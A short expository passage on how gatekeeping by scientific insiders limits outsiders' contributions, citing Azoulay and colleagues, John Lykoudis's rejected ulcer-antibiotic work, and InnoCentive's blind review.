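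Whether insiders will make that effort depends partly on whether they have learned to distrust outsiders and partly on who controls access to the field. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders entered only those subfields that were less hostile to outside ideas. John Lykoudis, for example, had relevant experience as a doctor but could not publish his work on treating ulcers with antibiotics. InnoCentive's blind review avoided part of this problem because companies could not reject a solution based on the solver's field.
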